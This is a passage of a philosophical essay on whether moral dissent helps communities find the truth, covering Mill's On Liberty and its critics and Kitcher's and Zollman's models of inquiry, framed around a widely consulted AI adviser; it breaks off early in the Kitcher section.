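# Mill, Kitcher and Zollman on the Value of Moral Dissent, and What One Widely Consulted AI Adviser Would Change

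## The question and the terms it needs

Moral dissent means holding and voicing a moral view that most of one's community rejects. Philosophers have defended it on several grounds, including the dissenter's right to speak. One defence is that a community finds the truth more reliably when some of its members disagree. This is a truth-tracking argument, meaning one that values a practice because it makes a community more likely to believe what is true. John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* in 1859. In 1990 the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher worked out mathematically how researchers ought to divide themselves among rival theories. Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher of science, published models in 2007 and 2010 of research communities that settle on an answer too early. Kitcher and Zollman were writing about science. The question of whether such reasoning also holds for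 moral beliefs is older than AI, but it has taken a new form now that AI systems will answer almost any moral question for almost anyone.

Suppose a woman's father is eighty-four, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. His doctor recommends a care home, but he understands the risk and refuses to go. He depends on her for shopping and money, so she could force him to move, and she does not know whether that would be kind or wrong. She asks an AI system. It gives a thoughtful answer that covers both sides and leans towards the move, on the ground that another fall would probably reduce his independence more than the home would. She finds this convincing and goes ahead. Meanwhile, a great many other people who ask the same system about their own parents get much the same answer.

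If a widely consulted AI adviser is right about moral questions more often than most people are, does the community lose anything when its members stop disagreeing with it?

Some invented numbers show why this is hard. Suppose the system answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly, while the daughter, thinking alone, answers 70 correctly, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. She will then disagree with it on 34 questions and be wrong on 27 of them, so anyone advising her would tell her to go along with it. But on the other 7 she was right, and if everybody takes the same advice, nobody will be left who holds the right view on those questions and could argue for it. Preserving the disagreement, however, means letting people make the 27 mistakes, and mistakes in ethics often harm someone else, in this case an old man who could fall down the stairs.

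Deference is adopting a view because an adviser holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. If the daughter instead weighed the reasons and found them good, the system persuaded her, which most people would think more respectable. Either way, she ends up agreeing with the system, and so do the others who asked it.

### How many people, and how many advisers

A shared adviser is a single AI system that many members of a community consult on moral questions. The closest existing examples are ChatGPT and Gemini. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than a billion monthly users of its Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

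We cannot add the two numbers, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. Both also count all users, including people who have never asked a moral question. Even so, if only one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users asked one question like the daughter's each week, that company's products would receive 12 million such questions a week.

"One adviser" is still an idealisation. The analytics firm Comscore, whose figures Rijo relays, estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. (Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels.) Also in June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had lost its majority. Even people who use the same app may consult different models. Since October 2026, Google has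 kept free Gemini accounts on a model named Flash-Lite and reserved its stronger models for subscribers. So there are really a few very large advisers, each in several versions. How misleading the idealisation is depends on how much their moral advice differs.

### What the adviser would have to be right about

"Right more often than most people" assumes that moral questions have right answers. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and about what would make an answer right.

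A moral realist thinks there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. Either it is wrong to move this man out of his house against his will or it isn't, and the adviser is right if its answer matches the fact. Truth-tracking arguments fit realism most easily, because there are facts for the community to find. But nobody can look up the moral facts and mark the adviser's answers against them, so no one could directly measure the score of 90 in the example above.

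For a constructivist, correct morality is whatever a suitable procedure yields. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and T. M. Scanlon looked for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. These procedures are hypothetical, and real dissenters matter mainly as a source of information. The father's refusal, for instance, is some evidence of what a person in his position could reasonably reject. Jürgen Habermas wanted the people affected to actually hold the discussion. On such a view, dissent is part of the procedure, and an adviser that ended the discussion early would remove part of what makes any answer correct, however good its own answer was.

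Some moral sceptics deny that there are moral truths. On their view, "right more often" means nothing when said of moral verdicts, so truth-tracking arguments don't apply to them. But much of the daughter's question is factual, such as how likely another fall is and how men like her father fare after such a move. An adviser can be wrong about these facts, and a dissenter can catch the mistake. Other sceptics accept that there may be a best answer but deny that anyone could know it. They reject the supposition that started the discussion, because on their view nobody could have grounds for thinking the system more reliable than the daughter.

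### What is good for one inquirer and what is good for the group

A doctor treating a patient does best to prescribe the drug with the better record so far. If every doctor does that, nobody finds out whether the other drug's poor start was bad luck.

An epistemic community is a group of people who investigate the same question and learn from one another. Such a group can fail even when every member behaves sensibly. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of research on how beliefs spread, illustrates this with a bag that holds either mostly red marbles or mostly blue ones. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, and each then guesses aloud which colour is more common, wanting only to be correct. If the first person draws two red and one blue, she announces red. Suppose the second draws two blue and one red. She can work out that the first saw at least two reds, so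 between them they have seen either three of each colour or four red and two blue, and she announces red as well. The third person also draws two blue and one red, but he has heard "red" twice, so he announces red too. By now the announcements carry hardly any information about the draws. If twenty people take turns and all but the first draw two blue and one red, the group will have seen 39 blue marbles and 21 red ones, but all twenty people will have announced red.

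Nobody in the story reasoned badly. The trap depends on everyone's private evidence being fairly weak. If there is always some chance that a person will see something strong enough to outweigh any number of announcements, the group eventually gets to the truth. Zollman reports that when experimenters put paid volunteers in this position, the groups wasted information much as the theory predicts. But some volunteers stuck to their own draw even when it conflicted with the earlier announcements, which gave everyone after them something to learn from. They were dissenters in a small way, and the group gained from behaviour that is a mistake under the model.

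Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, stated the general claim that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. The independence thesis is both claims together. It implies that advice on how one person should inquire does not settle how a community should, or the other way round.

To prove versions of it, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues imagined scientists who repeatedly choose between options of unknown quality and learn about an option only when someone tries it. This is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Each scientist sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. A method of choosing is good for a lone scientist if her probability of picking a best option approaches 1 over time. A set of methods is good for a group if, whenever the group uses all the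 methods in the set and no others, every member's probability of picking a best option approaches 1.

Suppose a scientist at stage *n* tries an option at random with probability 1/*n*^*r* and otherwise chooses whatever has done best so far. Here *r* is the number of experiments she has seen divided by the number she has run herself, so the more she can learn from other people's work, the less she explores. This is a reasonable habit. If she works alone, she sees only her own experiments and *r* is 1. The expected number of random trials is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so she never stops trying things and eventually finds a best option. If she has two colleagues who work at the same pace and share everything, *r* is 3. She can then expect to make only 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, or about 1.2, random trials in an endless career. If her colleagues behave the same way, a good option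 that does badly at first through bad luck may never be tried again.

The opposite case is a community of partisans. Each scientist has a favourite option, which she tries with probability 1/*n* at stage *n*, and otherwise she too chooses the option with the best record so far. By herself she can get stuck on a worse option, because she only ever tries her favourite and the current leader. But if every option has at least one partisan and results spread through the network, everybody ends up choosing well, because someone always keeps trying the best option. These partisans respond to evidence but never drop their favourite altogether.

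Individual and group rationality can diverge only so far. Some methods lead a scientist to a best option regardless of who her colleagues are, even if they never learn anything, and a group in which everyone uses such a method also succeeds. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues therefore call their support for the thesis "qualified". Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the thesis as theory but distrust analyses of real life that find rational groups with irrational members. They reinterpret cascades like the one with the marbles as cooperation between inquirers. On such a reading, the volunteer who announces her own draw may be contributing to a common pool of information, which is not irrational.

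All this shows that deferring might be the best policy for the daughter but a poor one if everybody adopted it. It does not show that moral advice works that way. The theorems describe what happens in the limit of endless inquiry, and she has to decide before her father falls again. They also assume that trying an option yields a result everyone can recognise as better or worse, which is often reasonable for drugs but much less clearly so for ways of treating one's father.

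### How an opinion goes missing

One possible view is that a competent man's refusal to leave home settles the matter, even if staying there will probably shorten his life. This view can be missing from a community's discussions for quite different reasons. The government may forbid anyone to publish it. The law may allow it, but daughters who believe it keep quiet because their brothers and neighbours would call them negligent. Or nobody may believe it, because everyone who might have reached it with more thought asked for advice on the first evening, got a sensible answer and stopped thinking about the question.

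People often use "silencing" for bans, social pressure and cases where nobody arrives at an opinion any more, but the remedies differ. A banned opinion still has believers, and repealing the ban lets them speak. An opinion under social pressure also has believers, and an anonymous survey would find them. In the third case, neither repeal nor a survey would help because the opinion has no believers, and quite possibly no one has done anything wrong.

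Opinions disappear like this all the time, often with good reason. Hardly anyone today concludes that a creditor may enslave a debtor, and that is no loss. Someone who accepts a truth-tracking argument should worry about premature convergence, in which a community settles on an inferior option before anyone has properly tried the better one. A community that has converged too early looks to its members very much like one that has found the answer, because in both cases everybody agrees.

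A shared adviser bans nothing and need not shame anyone, although a brother who can say that even the AI agrees with him does add some pressure. If it reduces dissent, it will probably do so mainly because fewer people will reach a dissenting view. Mill's chapter on free discussion, excerpted at length in the University of Notre Dame's *Why should we listen to, and encourage, dissent?*, is mostly about opinions that "law or public feeling" will not tolerate. But he also saw that an opinion might have no one to voice it. If the important truths have no opponents, he wrote, "it is indispensable to imagine them" and to supply them with the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent.

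## 1859: Mill's case for hearing dissent, and its critics

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill devotes a chapter mainly to the case for listening to real opponents, though he also recommends inventing them where none exist. Few English readers by then needed persuading that a tyrant should not control the press, so Mill skips that argument. He imagines a government that agrees entirely with its people and would silence only those the public also wants to silence, and he denies that even this government has the right to do so. If all mankind but one agreed, he argues, they would have no more right to silence that one person than he, given the power, would have to silence them.

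Mill objects to silencing even one person mainly because it robs everyone else, including people not yet born. Those who reject the silenced opinion lose more than those who hold it, because they lose the chance to discover that they are wrong or, if they are right, to see more clearly why. Mill argues for this in three parts, supposing first that the opinion is true, then that it is false, and then that it is partly true.

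### If the silenced opinion is true

The argument for this case is short, although its examples fill many pages. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. People can be wrong about anything, including what they feel surest of, so an opinion that a community wants to silence may be true.
2. People can also correct their mistakes, but only by experience and discussion together. Experience alone is not enough, because somebody has to work out what it means.
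3. Discussion corrects a mistaken opinion only if someone puts the case against it.
4. So a community that silences the case against an opinion gives up its means of finding out that the opinion is wrong.
5. Someone who can be wrong has good reason to rely on an opinion only while others are free to refute it and have not managed to.
6. So a community that silences the critics of an opinion also loses its good reason for relying on that opinion.

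In the short exposition *On Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Larvor identifies two premises on which the rest of Mill's case depends, that people are fallible and that their mistakes can be corrected. Critics would have little to offer if people never made mistakes, and there would be little point in insisting on discussion if it could not correct them.

Mill complains that everyone admits to being fallible but hardly anyone takes precautions against it. A calculation shows why the admission ought to matter. Suppose someone holds 100 beliefs that are independent of one another, and she is 95% sure of each, with well-judged confidence. The chance that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. She should expect about five to be false, even though she would be right to bet heavily on any one of them.

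The figure depends on the beliefs being independent, which real beliefs often aren't. If all 100 came from one holy book, they might be either all true or all false, and the chance that all were true would be 95%. But a single mistake would then make all 100 false. Mill had something like this in mind when he wrote about people who distrust their own judgement and instead trust "the world", by which they mean the part of it they happen to meet, such as their party, church or class. He says the same causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

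The calculation does not show which five of her beliefs are false, and it gives her no reason to stop acting on them. Mill gives his opponents a good argument here. Governments act on uncertain judgement all the time. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. By the same reasoning, his opponents can argue, governments should be able to ban a doctrine when they are sure, after careful thought, that it is false and dangerous.

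Mill answers that a ban assumes much more than a tax or a war does. A government may treat an opinion as true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but a ban assumes its truth "for the purpose of not permitting its refutation". A government that goes to war on a false belief can still learn of its mistake from people who oppose the war, unless it also bans their opposition.

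Mill calls all silencing of discussion an "assumption of infallibility". By this he means "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling sure of something. He condemns it even when someone does it on behalf of his own most solemn convictions. By this standard, a daughter can be certain that her father should move into a care home without doing anything improper, but she would be assuming infallibility if she hid from her brother the letter in which their father explained why he wanted to stay at home.

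Mill argues that a censor cannot avoid the charge by banning an opinion as harmful while leaving open whether it is false. People also disagree about which opinions are harmful, and that question needs discussion just as much. Mill adds that they cannot discuss it properly without considering whether the opinion is true, because he thinks a belief's truth is part of its usefulness.

### Socrates, Jesus and Marcus Aurelius

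Mill takes his examples from religion and morals, where he expected his readers to find free discussion hardest to accept. An Athenian court convicted Socrates of impiety and corrupting the young, and Mill sees every reason to believe it did so honestly. He thinks the high priest who tore his robes at the words of Jesus was probably as sincere as the respectable and pious men of Victorian England, and that most of those who shuddered at the priest's conduct would have done the same in his place.

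The example Mill finds most striking is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He was a just and gentle ruler whose ethical writings, in Mill's view, hardly differ from the teachings of Christ. Yet he authorised the persecution of Christians because he believed that reverence for the existing gods held society together and that the new religion would dissolve it. In 1859, Christians who wanted to punish atheists likewise said that atheism would dissolve society. Mill concludes that anyone tempted to punish an opinion should ask whether they are wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

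These cases show that intelligent, sincere and virtuous people can silence someone who is right, but not how often the silenced are right. Mill chose them with hindsight. A list of condemned teachers who taught nonsense would presumably be much longer, but nobody has kept one. For his opening premise, that a silenced opinion may be true, Mill needs only to show that this is possible. But how much a community should do to guard against silencing true opinions depends on how often silenced opinions are true, and three famous trials and persecutions are poor evidence of that.

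Some defenders of persecution accepted the examples but drew a different conclusion from them. Samuel Johnson had held that persecution is an ordeal which truth ought to undergo and always survives. Mill thinks this is a shabby way to treat the people who bring us new truths, and that it is false that truth always survives it. The Reformation, he says, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Even after Luther, Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire rooted out Protestantism. Christianity survived in Rome because the persecutions were short and separated by long quiet intervals.

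In Mill's view, truth's only real advantage is that someone will generally rediscover it, and one of these rediscoveries will eventually come at a time when nobody suppresses it. That may take centuries, and it requires people who still think about the question for themselves.

Mill thought that in the England of his day, social stigma silenced more people than the law did. An employer who dismisses a man for his opinions can frighten him as effectively as a magistrate can. Such intolerance "roots out no opinions" but leads people to disguise them. He thought it most harmed people who were not heretics, because they were afraid to follow a line of thought that might lead to a shocking conclusion.

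He then goes further, claiming that truth gains more from the errors of someone who studies and thinks for himself than from the true opinions of people who never let themselves think. He does not argue for this claim there, and it is far from obvious. One way it could be true appears in the bandit model of Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, where partisans never quite give up on a favourite option.

### Must a censor think himself infallible?

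James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who later became a judge, admired *On Liberty* when it came out. By 1871, when he was serving in the government of India, he had doubts. The biography *James Fitzjames Stephen* records a friendly letter in which he told Mill he hoped one day to publish "certain qualifications" to the essay. In 1873 he published a book-length attack on it, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*. Stuart Warner's foreword, reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), lists many of Stephen's charges, among them that freedom of thought does not lead towards truth in the way Mill suggests. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote an unfriendly review of the book but granted that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*, according to a summary of Sidgwick's *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*.

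Stephen denied that suppressing an opinion requires a claim to infallibility. He argued that a legislator may think an opinion probably false, or only that spreading it does more harm than good, and ban it on the balance of probabilities as he would ban anything else. He saw liberty as a means to the well-being of society. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, he wrote that the sensible course was to ask, case by case, what good and harm compulsion and liberty had each done in practice.

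This is correct as a point about what censors believe. The woman with 100 beliefs could ban every opinion that contradicts them while admitting that she was probably silencing about five truths. Mill's record also supports Stephen. Macleod (2021) points out in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* that Mill, in an 1834 article, was willing to stop newspapers from reporting people's private misconduct even when the reports were true. Someone can support such a ban without judging the reports to be false.

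Piers Norris Turner proposed a better reading of the "assumption of infallibility" in a 2013 article and restated it in *Introduction* (Turner, 2021), the opening essay of a journal symposium on Mill. On this reading, the phrase describes the position a censor takes, whatever he believes about himself. By banning discussion indefinitely, he places his judgement above that of everyone who will have to decide the question later, perhaps with better evidence. Only someone who could not be wrong would be entitled to do that. The woman who admits to about five mistakes still places her judgement above her successors', since admitting the mistakes does not help them find out what they are.

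Stephen could answer that a later parliament can repeal a ban. But anyone arguing for repeal would have to say that the banned opinion may be true, or at least harmless, and the ban prevents that discussion. A rule against printing the names of adulterers is different, because people can argue about the rule without naming any. Turner's reading therefore explains how Mill could accept the rule about private misconduct and still reject a ban on a doctrine. It also explains why the length of a ban matters. Mill was willing to consider restrictions in "moments of panic", and a restriction that soon ends leaves the question to later judges.

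Mill's argument is still too strong where he says that complete freedom to contradict an opinion is the only condition on which we can have "any rational assurance of being right". A law against denying that Paris is in France would be foolish, but it would not make anyone less entitled to believe that it is, because people have many other ways of checking. The fifth premise is much more plausible where we know the case for and against an opinion mainly through what other people tell us, as we do with much of morals and politics.

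Mill wrote that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were free to question it. Larvor notes that people have since had to give up their certainty that Newton had given the final truth about gravity.

### Whether open discussion favours the truth

Refuting the case for censorship would not by itself show that free discussion makes a community's beliefs more accurate. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Goldman and the economist Cox examined the claim, familiar from American law, that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech. They cite Mill and John Milton among its classic sources and conclude that the claim fails.

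Competitive markets are good at giving people what they will pay for, which may be truth, entertainment or reassurance. Buyers of information may also never be able to tell that a message was false, whereas someone who buys a bad kettle finds out when she fills it. Goldman and Cox cite the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they will not pay what a good car is worth and owners of good cars stop offering them. They also note that even in physics, published correction notices do not seem very effective at stopping others from repeating the error.

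Suppose a community is right on 95 questions out of 100, and that over a generation open discussion corrects 60% of its false beliefs but leads people to abandon 2% of their true ones. Discussion then removes three mistakes and adds 1.9, leaving the community right on about 96 questions. If people abandon 4% of their true beliefs instead, discussion adds 3.8 mistakes and the community ends up right on about 94.

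Let *p* be the share of beliefs that are already true, *c* the chance that discussion corrects a false belief and *d* the chance that it dislodges a true one. Discussion raises the number of true beliefs only if (1 − *p*)*c* > *pd*, or equivalently *c*/*d* > *p*/(1 − *p*). If a community is right 95% of the time, discussion has to be more than 19 times as likely to remove a given falsehood as a given truth, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. Waiting longer does not change this condition, because at fixed rates the share of true beliefs approaches *c*/(*c* + *d*), which is greater than *p* exactly when the same inequality holds.

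The better a community's opinions already are, the more discriminating its discussions must be to improve them. This is awkward for Mill, who hoped that opinions would keep getting better.

Macleod points out that Mill never thought free discussion sufficient for knowledge, since he knew that false beliefs can survive any amount of it. According to Larvor, Mill need only claim that free discussion is our best hope of correcting error. These replies answer the charge that Mill naively believed truth always wins. But Goldman and Cox dispute that free discussion is our best hope, since some regulated arrangement might do better. They end their article by comparing the free market in speech with adversarial argument of the kind found in courts, where American judges may keep relevant evidence from a jury if it is much more likely to mislead than to inform.

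Larvor himself largely shares this view. He describes Speakers' Corner in London's Hyde Park, where anyone may stand on a box and speak, as a place where no idea gets a proper test. By contrast, parliaments, courts and academic conferences have rules about who may speak and how, and a chair who has the final word. Yet Mill did not want the law to regulate public debate, because he expected the powerful to use such laws against the weak. Larvor finds no safe way to give society at large a chair, and in the end he relies on the goodwill of the people who argue.

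Mill's own text contains a stronger reply. The calculation starts from a figure of 95%, which somebody has to estimate. A community learns how reliable its opinions are largely by seeing which of them survive criticism. If it stops the criticism, it cannot keep citing its high score as the reason for having stopped. This reply is compatible with courts restricting evidence, because a judge who excludes evidence from one trial does not stop journalists and legal scholars from discussing it or attacking the rule that excluded it. Many strict forums can exist inside a public debate that nobody controls. But the reply cannot show that discussion passes the 19 to 1 test on any particular subject, because that depends on how well people can recognise a good argument.

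### A true belief that nobody argues about

Counting true beliefs leaves out how people hold them. In the second part of his case, Mill supposes that the received opinion is true. He says that unless people discuss it "fully, frequently, and fearlessly", they will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They will forget the reasons for it and, in time, what it means.

Mill grants that pupils can learn geometry without ever meeting anyone who denies the theorems, because in mathematics all the argument is on one side. But in morals, religion and politics, he thinks, three-quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists in explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals. Someone who has never heard the rival opinions has therefore missed most of the case for his own. He may be right, but he has no ground for preferring his opinion to the others.

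Mill thinks it isn't enough for a learner to hear the rival arguments from his own teachers, who will present them with the refutations attached. He wants the learner to hear them "from persons who actually believe them" and who argue for them as well as they can, so that he feels the full force of the difficulty. Hearing from believers also helps in practice, because a brother who favours the care home can list their father's reasons for staying out of it, but will tend to list the ones he knows how to answer. Their father may have a reason the brother never thought of, or he may give a weight nobody else would to a familiar one, such as not wanting to leave the house his wife died in.

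Some people in 1859 thought that ordinary believers did not need to hear objections to their beliefs. It was enough, they said, if somebody could answer the objections and everyone else could trust that the experts had dealt with them. Mill's reply to this defence of deference is limited. He grants, for the sake of argument, that most people may believe on trust, but he says that the experts must still hear the objections in their most difficult form, and that the objectors must be free to say that an answer did not satisfy them. This protects dissenters but does not show that anyone other than the experts has to listen to them. Mill clearly wanted more than that. He compares this division between experts and everyone else with the Catholic practice of letting priests read heretical books while generally forbidding them to the laity.

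Mill uses the Christians around him to show that when people stop discussing a belief, they forget its meaning as well as the reasons for it. These Christians believe that the poor are blessed and that they should give what they have to the poor. They believe this sincerely, as people believe what they have always heard praised and never discussed, but they look to their neighbours to decide how to act. The early Christians, who had to defend their faith against enemies, knew what it required of them. Mill writes that "both teachers and learners go to sleep at their post" once there is no enemy in the field.

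The point holds outside religion. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, and few people have ever had to argue that it is. Someone who has never made the argument may not know whether she objects to the cruelty or to one person's owning another. If she doesn't, she won't know what to say about a kind master.

Mill's claim about reasons is more convincing than his claim about meaning. Giving money away is expensive, so Christians might avoid it however often they debated the Sermon on the Mount. Mill also concedes that people learn the full meaning of many truths only through experience, usually painful, whether or not anyone has argued with them.

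One might also ask whether this is still an argument about tracking truth, since the community has the right belief either way. Macleod answers that Mill is after knowledge in a demanding sense, which a person has when she can connect a true belief to its grounds and implications and can meet the arguments against it. But even someone who cares only about the number of true beliefs has a reason to worry, because, as Mill notes, unexamined beliefs tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". In the calculation above, a community that never practises defending its true beliefs raises *d*, the chance of being talked out of them.

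### When each side has part of the truth

Mill thinks that each side of a dispute usually has part of the truth. Popular opinions on subjects beyond the senses are often true but seldom the whole truth, and unpopular opinions tend to supply the part that was neglected. Supporters of an unpopular opinion usually exaggerate it and present it as the whole truth. Mill considers even Christian morality incomplete, because he thinks Europeans learned what they know of public duty from the Greeks and Romans.

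Mill's best example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation, science and modern philosophy, and greatly overrated their superiority to the ancients. Rousseau told them that artificial society corrupts people and that a simple life is better. Mill thinks the prevailing opinions were nearer the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error. But he also thinks Rousseau's doctrine included many of the truths they lacked, and that these truths were what remained after the excitement passed.

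So a dissenter can be more wrong than the majority and still have something to teach it. In the earlier example of 34 disagreements between the daughter and an AI system, each answer was either right or wrong, and the daughter was wrong 27 times. If moral opinions are usually partial truths, her reasons on some of those 27 questions may have included a consideration that the better answer missed, which this scoring leaves out.

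Mill thought politics works the same way. A country needs both a party of order and a party of reform, because few people can give property and equality, or liberty and discipline, their proper weight at once. The balance comes from a struggle between people who each care about one side. If either opinion deserves special encouragement, it is the one in the minority at the time, since that one is in danger of getting less than its due.

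Mill admits that the struggle often makes the combatants worse. They reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. The benefit goes to the calmer bystander who listens to both sides. His argument therefore depends on enough bystanders hearing both sides. If everyone joined a party and heard only that party's speakers, a society could have complete freedom of speech and gain very little from it.

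### How far the argument reaches

Free discussion can do harm, for example by making sectarian hatred worse, and Mill's defence of it does not depend on denying this. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, compares Mill's defences of free discussion and free trade. In both cases, society is entitled in principle to interfere but does better not to, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

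Macleod thinks the chapter establishes less than that. Its argument appeals only to the value of knowing the truth, but Mill thought that other things were worth having too and that discussion had other effects. Even if experiments on human beings helped us find the truth, it would not follow that we should permit them. Macleod therefore reads the chapter as setting out rules for discussion as a practice that aims at knowledge, just as medicine has rules suited to its aim of health. When the aims of different practices conflict, Mill's ultimate standard is human happiness, and he says repeatedly that every practical rule has exceptions.

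On this reading, the chapter covers stating and considering claims that can be true or false. This includes moral claims, because Mill thinks people can give evidence for and against them. A satirical cartoon may count if it helps people think about a policy. Burning a flag or playing a symphony generally does not count. For those, Macleod turns to Mill's next chapter, on individuality, where Mill also discusses "experiments in living". In most countries, free speech law has to settle many questions that an argument about knowledge cannot settle alone.

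As Turner observes, this makes Mill's absolute support for free discussion a claim about knowledge only, "despite appearances". Mill's wording strongly suggests a broader claim. He calls the power to silence opinion illegitimate and says that the best government has no more right to it than the worst, which is an odd way to state a rule that other considerations might outweigh. But to show that they never outweigh it, he would need to examine all the other effects of discussion, and the chapter does not try to. Macleod's version claims less, and the chapter's argument is enough to support it.

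If Macleod is right, the knowledge gained from dissent is one consideration among several, and someone has to weigh it against the harm that mistaken dissenters may do. Mill reduces that harm by separating speech from action. "No one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions", he writes at the start of the next chapter, in a passage that Macleod quotes. A woman who believes that frail parents should always decide for themselves can argue for this while her own father lives safely in a care home. The community then hears her opinion without her father risking a fall at home.

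### The paradox of moral progress

If discussion gradually leads people to the right moral views, as Mill hopes, the opponents who kept those views alive will disappear. Mill himself asks whether some people must persist in error so that others can understand the truth. Christian Seidel called a version of this problem Mill's paradox in an unpublished 2015 manuscript. Schmitz, in *A Millian Solution to the Paradox of Moral Progress*, a handout for a May 2025 workshop in Karlsruhe, develops it as follows. Moral progress consists in accumulating moral insights. A community can gain and keep these insights only if some of its members sincerely hold false beliefs. As the insights accumulate, fewer people hold false beliefs, so progress makes further progress harder.

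The paradox is less severe than this makes it sound, because a community needs different dissenters to gain an insight and to keep it. To gain one, it needs somebody who is right when most people are wrong. Once most people accept the insight, keeping it alive in Mill's sense requires somebody who still rejects it. Universal agreement that slavery is wrong removes only the defenders of slavery, and there may still be plenty of people with unpopular views about prisons or animals. Agreement on many questions could weaken the habit of dissent in general, but that is a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

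Mill denies that a truth loses its meaning for people once everyone accepts it. He thinks mankind is better off when more truths, and weightier ones, are no longer contested. He sees the loss of opponents as a real drawback, but one that the benefit of agreement outweighs. To make up for it, he wants teachers to find a way to confront pupils with the difficulties as vividly as a sincere opponent would. His models are Socrates, who showed people that they did not understand what they professed, and the formal disputations of medieval universities.

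Schmitz has three objections to staged dissent. It contradicts Mill's insistence that opponents be sincere. It requires people to overcome biases that Mill thought very hard to overcome. And if it worked, it would remove one of the main reasons for protecting real dissenters.

The charge of contradiction is a little unfair, since Mill offers staged opposition only as a substitute for use when the real thing "can no longer be had". But he did say that a learner must hear arguments from people who believe them, so he has to admit that the substitute will be worse. He also says that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people have never put themselves in the mental position of those who disagree with them, which does not inspire confidence in their ability to act the part. (He was thinking of human teachers, and whether a machine could do it better is another matter.)

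The worry about real dissenters has less force. Someone who plays an opponent can rehearse objections that people already know, which may help them understand a truth they already hold. But this is unlikely to teach them a truth that nobody in the room has thought of, or the missing part of one they hold. Mill's other two reasons for hearing dissenters would therefore still apply even if the staged debate were perfect.

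Schmitz's own solution gives up the idea that moral insights accumulate. He starts from Mill's remark, in the chapter's discussion of partial truths, that progress "for the most part only substitutes" one incomplete truth for another. Mill says the new truth is an improvement chiefly because it better suits the needs of the time. Schmitz compares a library that grows as people add volumes with one that stays the same size because each new volume replaces an old one.

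He gives two reasons why the second library might be ours. First, people usually adopt moral beliefs in connected clusters, and to make room for a new cluster they have to break up other beliefs they hold. Second, ideas fade when nobody pays attention to them. This view of knowledge need not be gloomy. Schmitz thinks Mill combined it with a belief that human happiness keeps growing, perhaps because institutions can outlive the beliefs they were founded on.

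If that is right, a community does not run out of possible dissenters, because every advance pushes aside some truth that a later dissenter can bring back. But this is a doubtful interpretation of Mill. He says that progress "ought to superadd" and blames its failure to do so on the one-sidedness of human minds. He also expects the number of settled truths to keep rising, which is hard to reconcile with a library that never grows.

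The solution also changes what dissent is good for. A dissenter in Schmitz's library helps the community recover the truths it currently needs, but the community will forget others as a result. Rousseau's readers may have learned the worth of a simple life and lost some justified confidence in science. It would be very hard to say whether they then knew more about how to live than their parents did, or only different things.

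## 1990: Kitcher on dividing inquirers between rival theories

Mill wanted communities to hear their dissenters, but he never said how many dissenters a community needs. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked a similar question about scientists and showed how to calculate an answer. Dividing cognitive labour means spreading inquirers across rival theories or methods, so that they don't all pursue the one that looks best.

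Kitcher begins with an example from chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Thirty years later Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that at noon Lavoisier performed an experiment that reversed the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to the new chemistry once they hear the result.

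None of the chemists in this example makes a mistake. But a ruler who could assign chemists to theories, and who wanted them to reach the truth eventually, would not assign them all to one theory because it led by two points. Kitcher thinks such a ruler would prefer some of the chemists to be a little slow to see which theory was ahead.

Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Kitcher agrees with the historian Thomas Kuhn that this was probably unreasonable of him, but thinks it was good for chemistry that someone gave the theory every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit was one of the few geologists who kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had moved, even though geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move them. Kitcher thinks the colleagues of both men had reason to be glad of them, although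 only du Toit turned out to be right.

### Return functions

Kitcher's main example concerns chemists who want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models out of something like toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays, and Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem".

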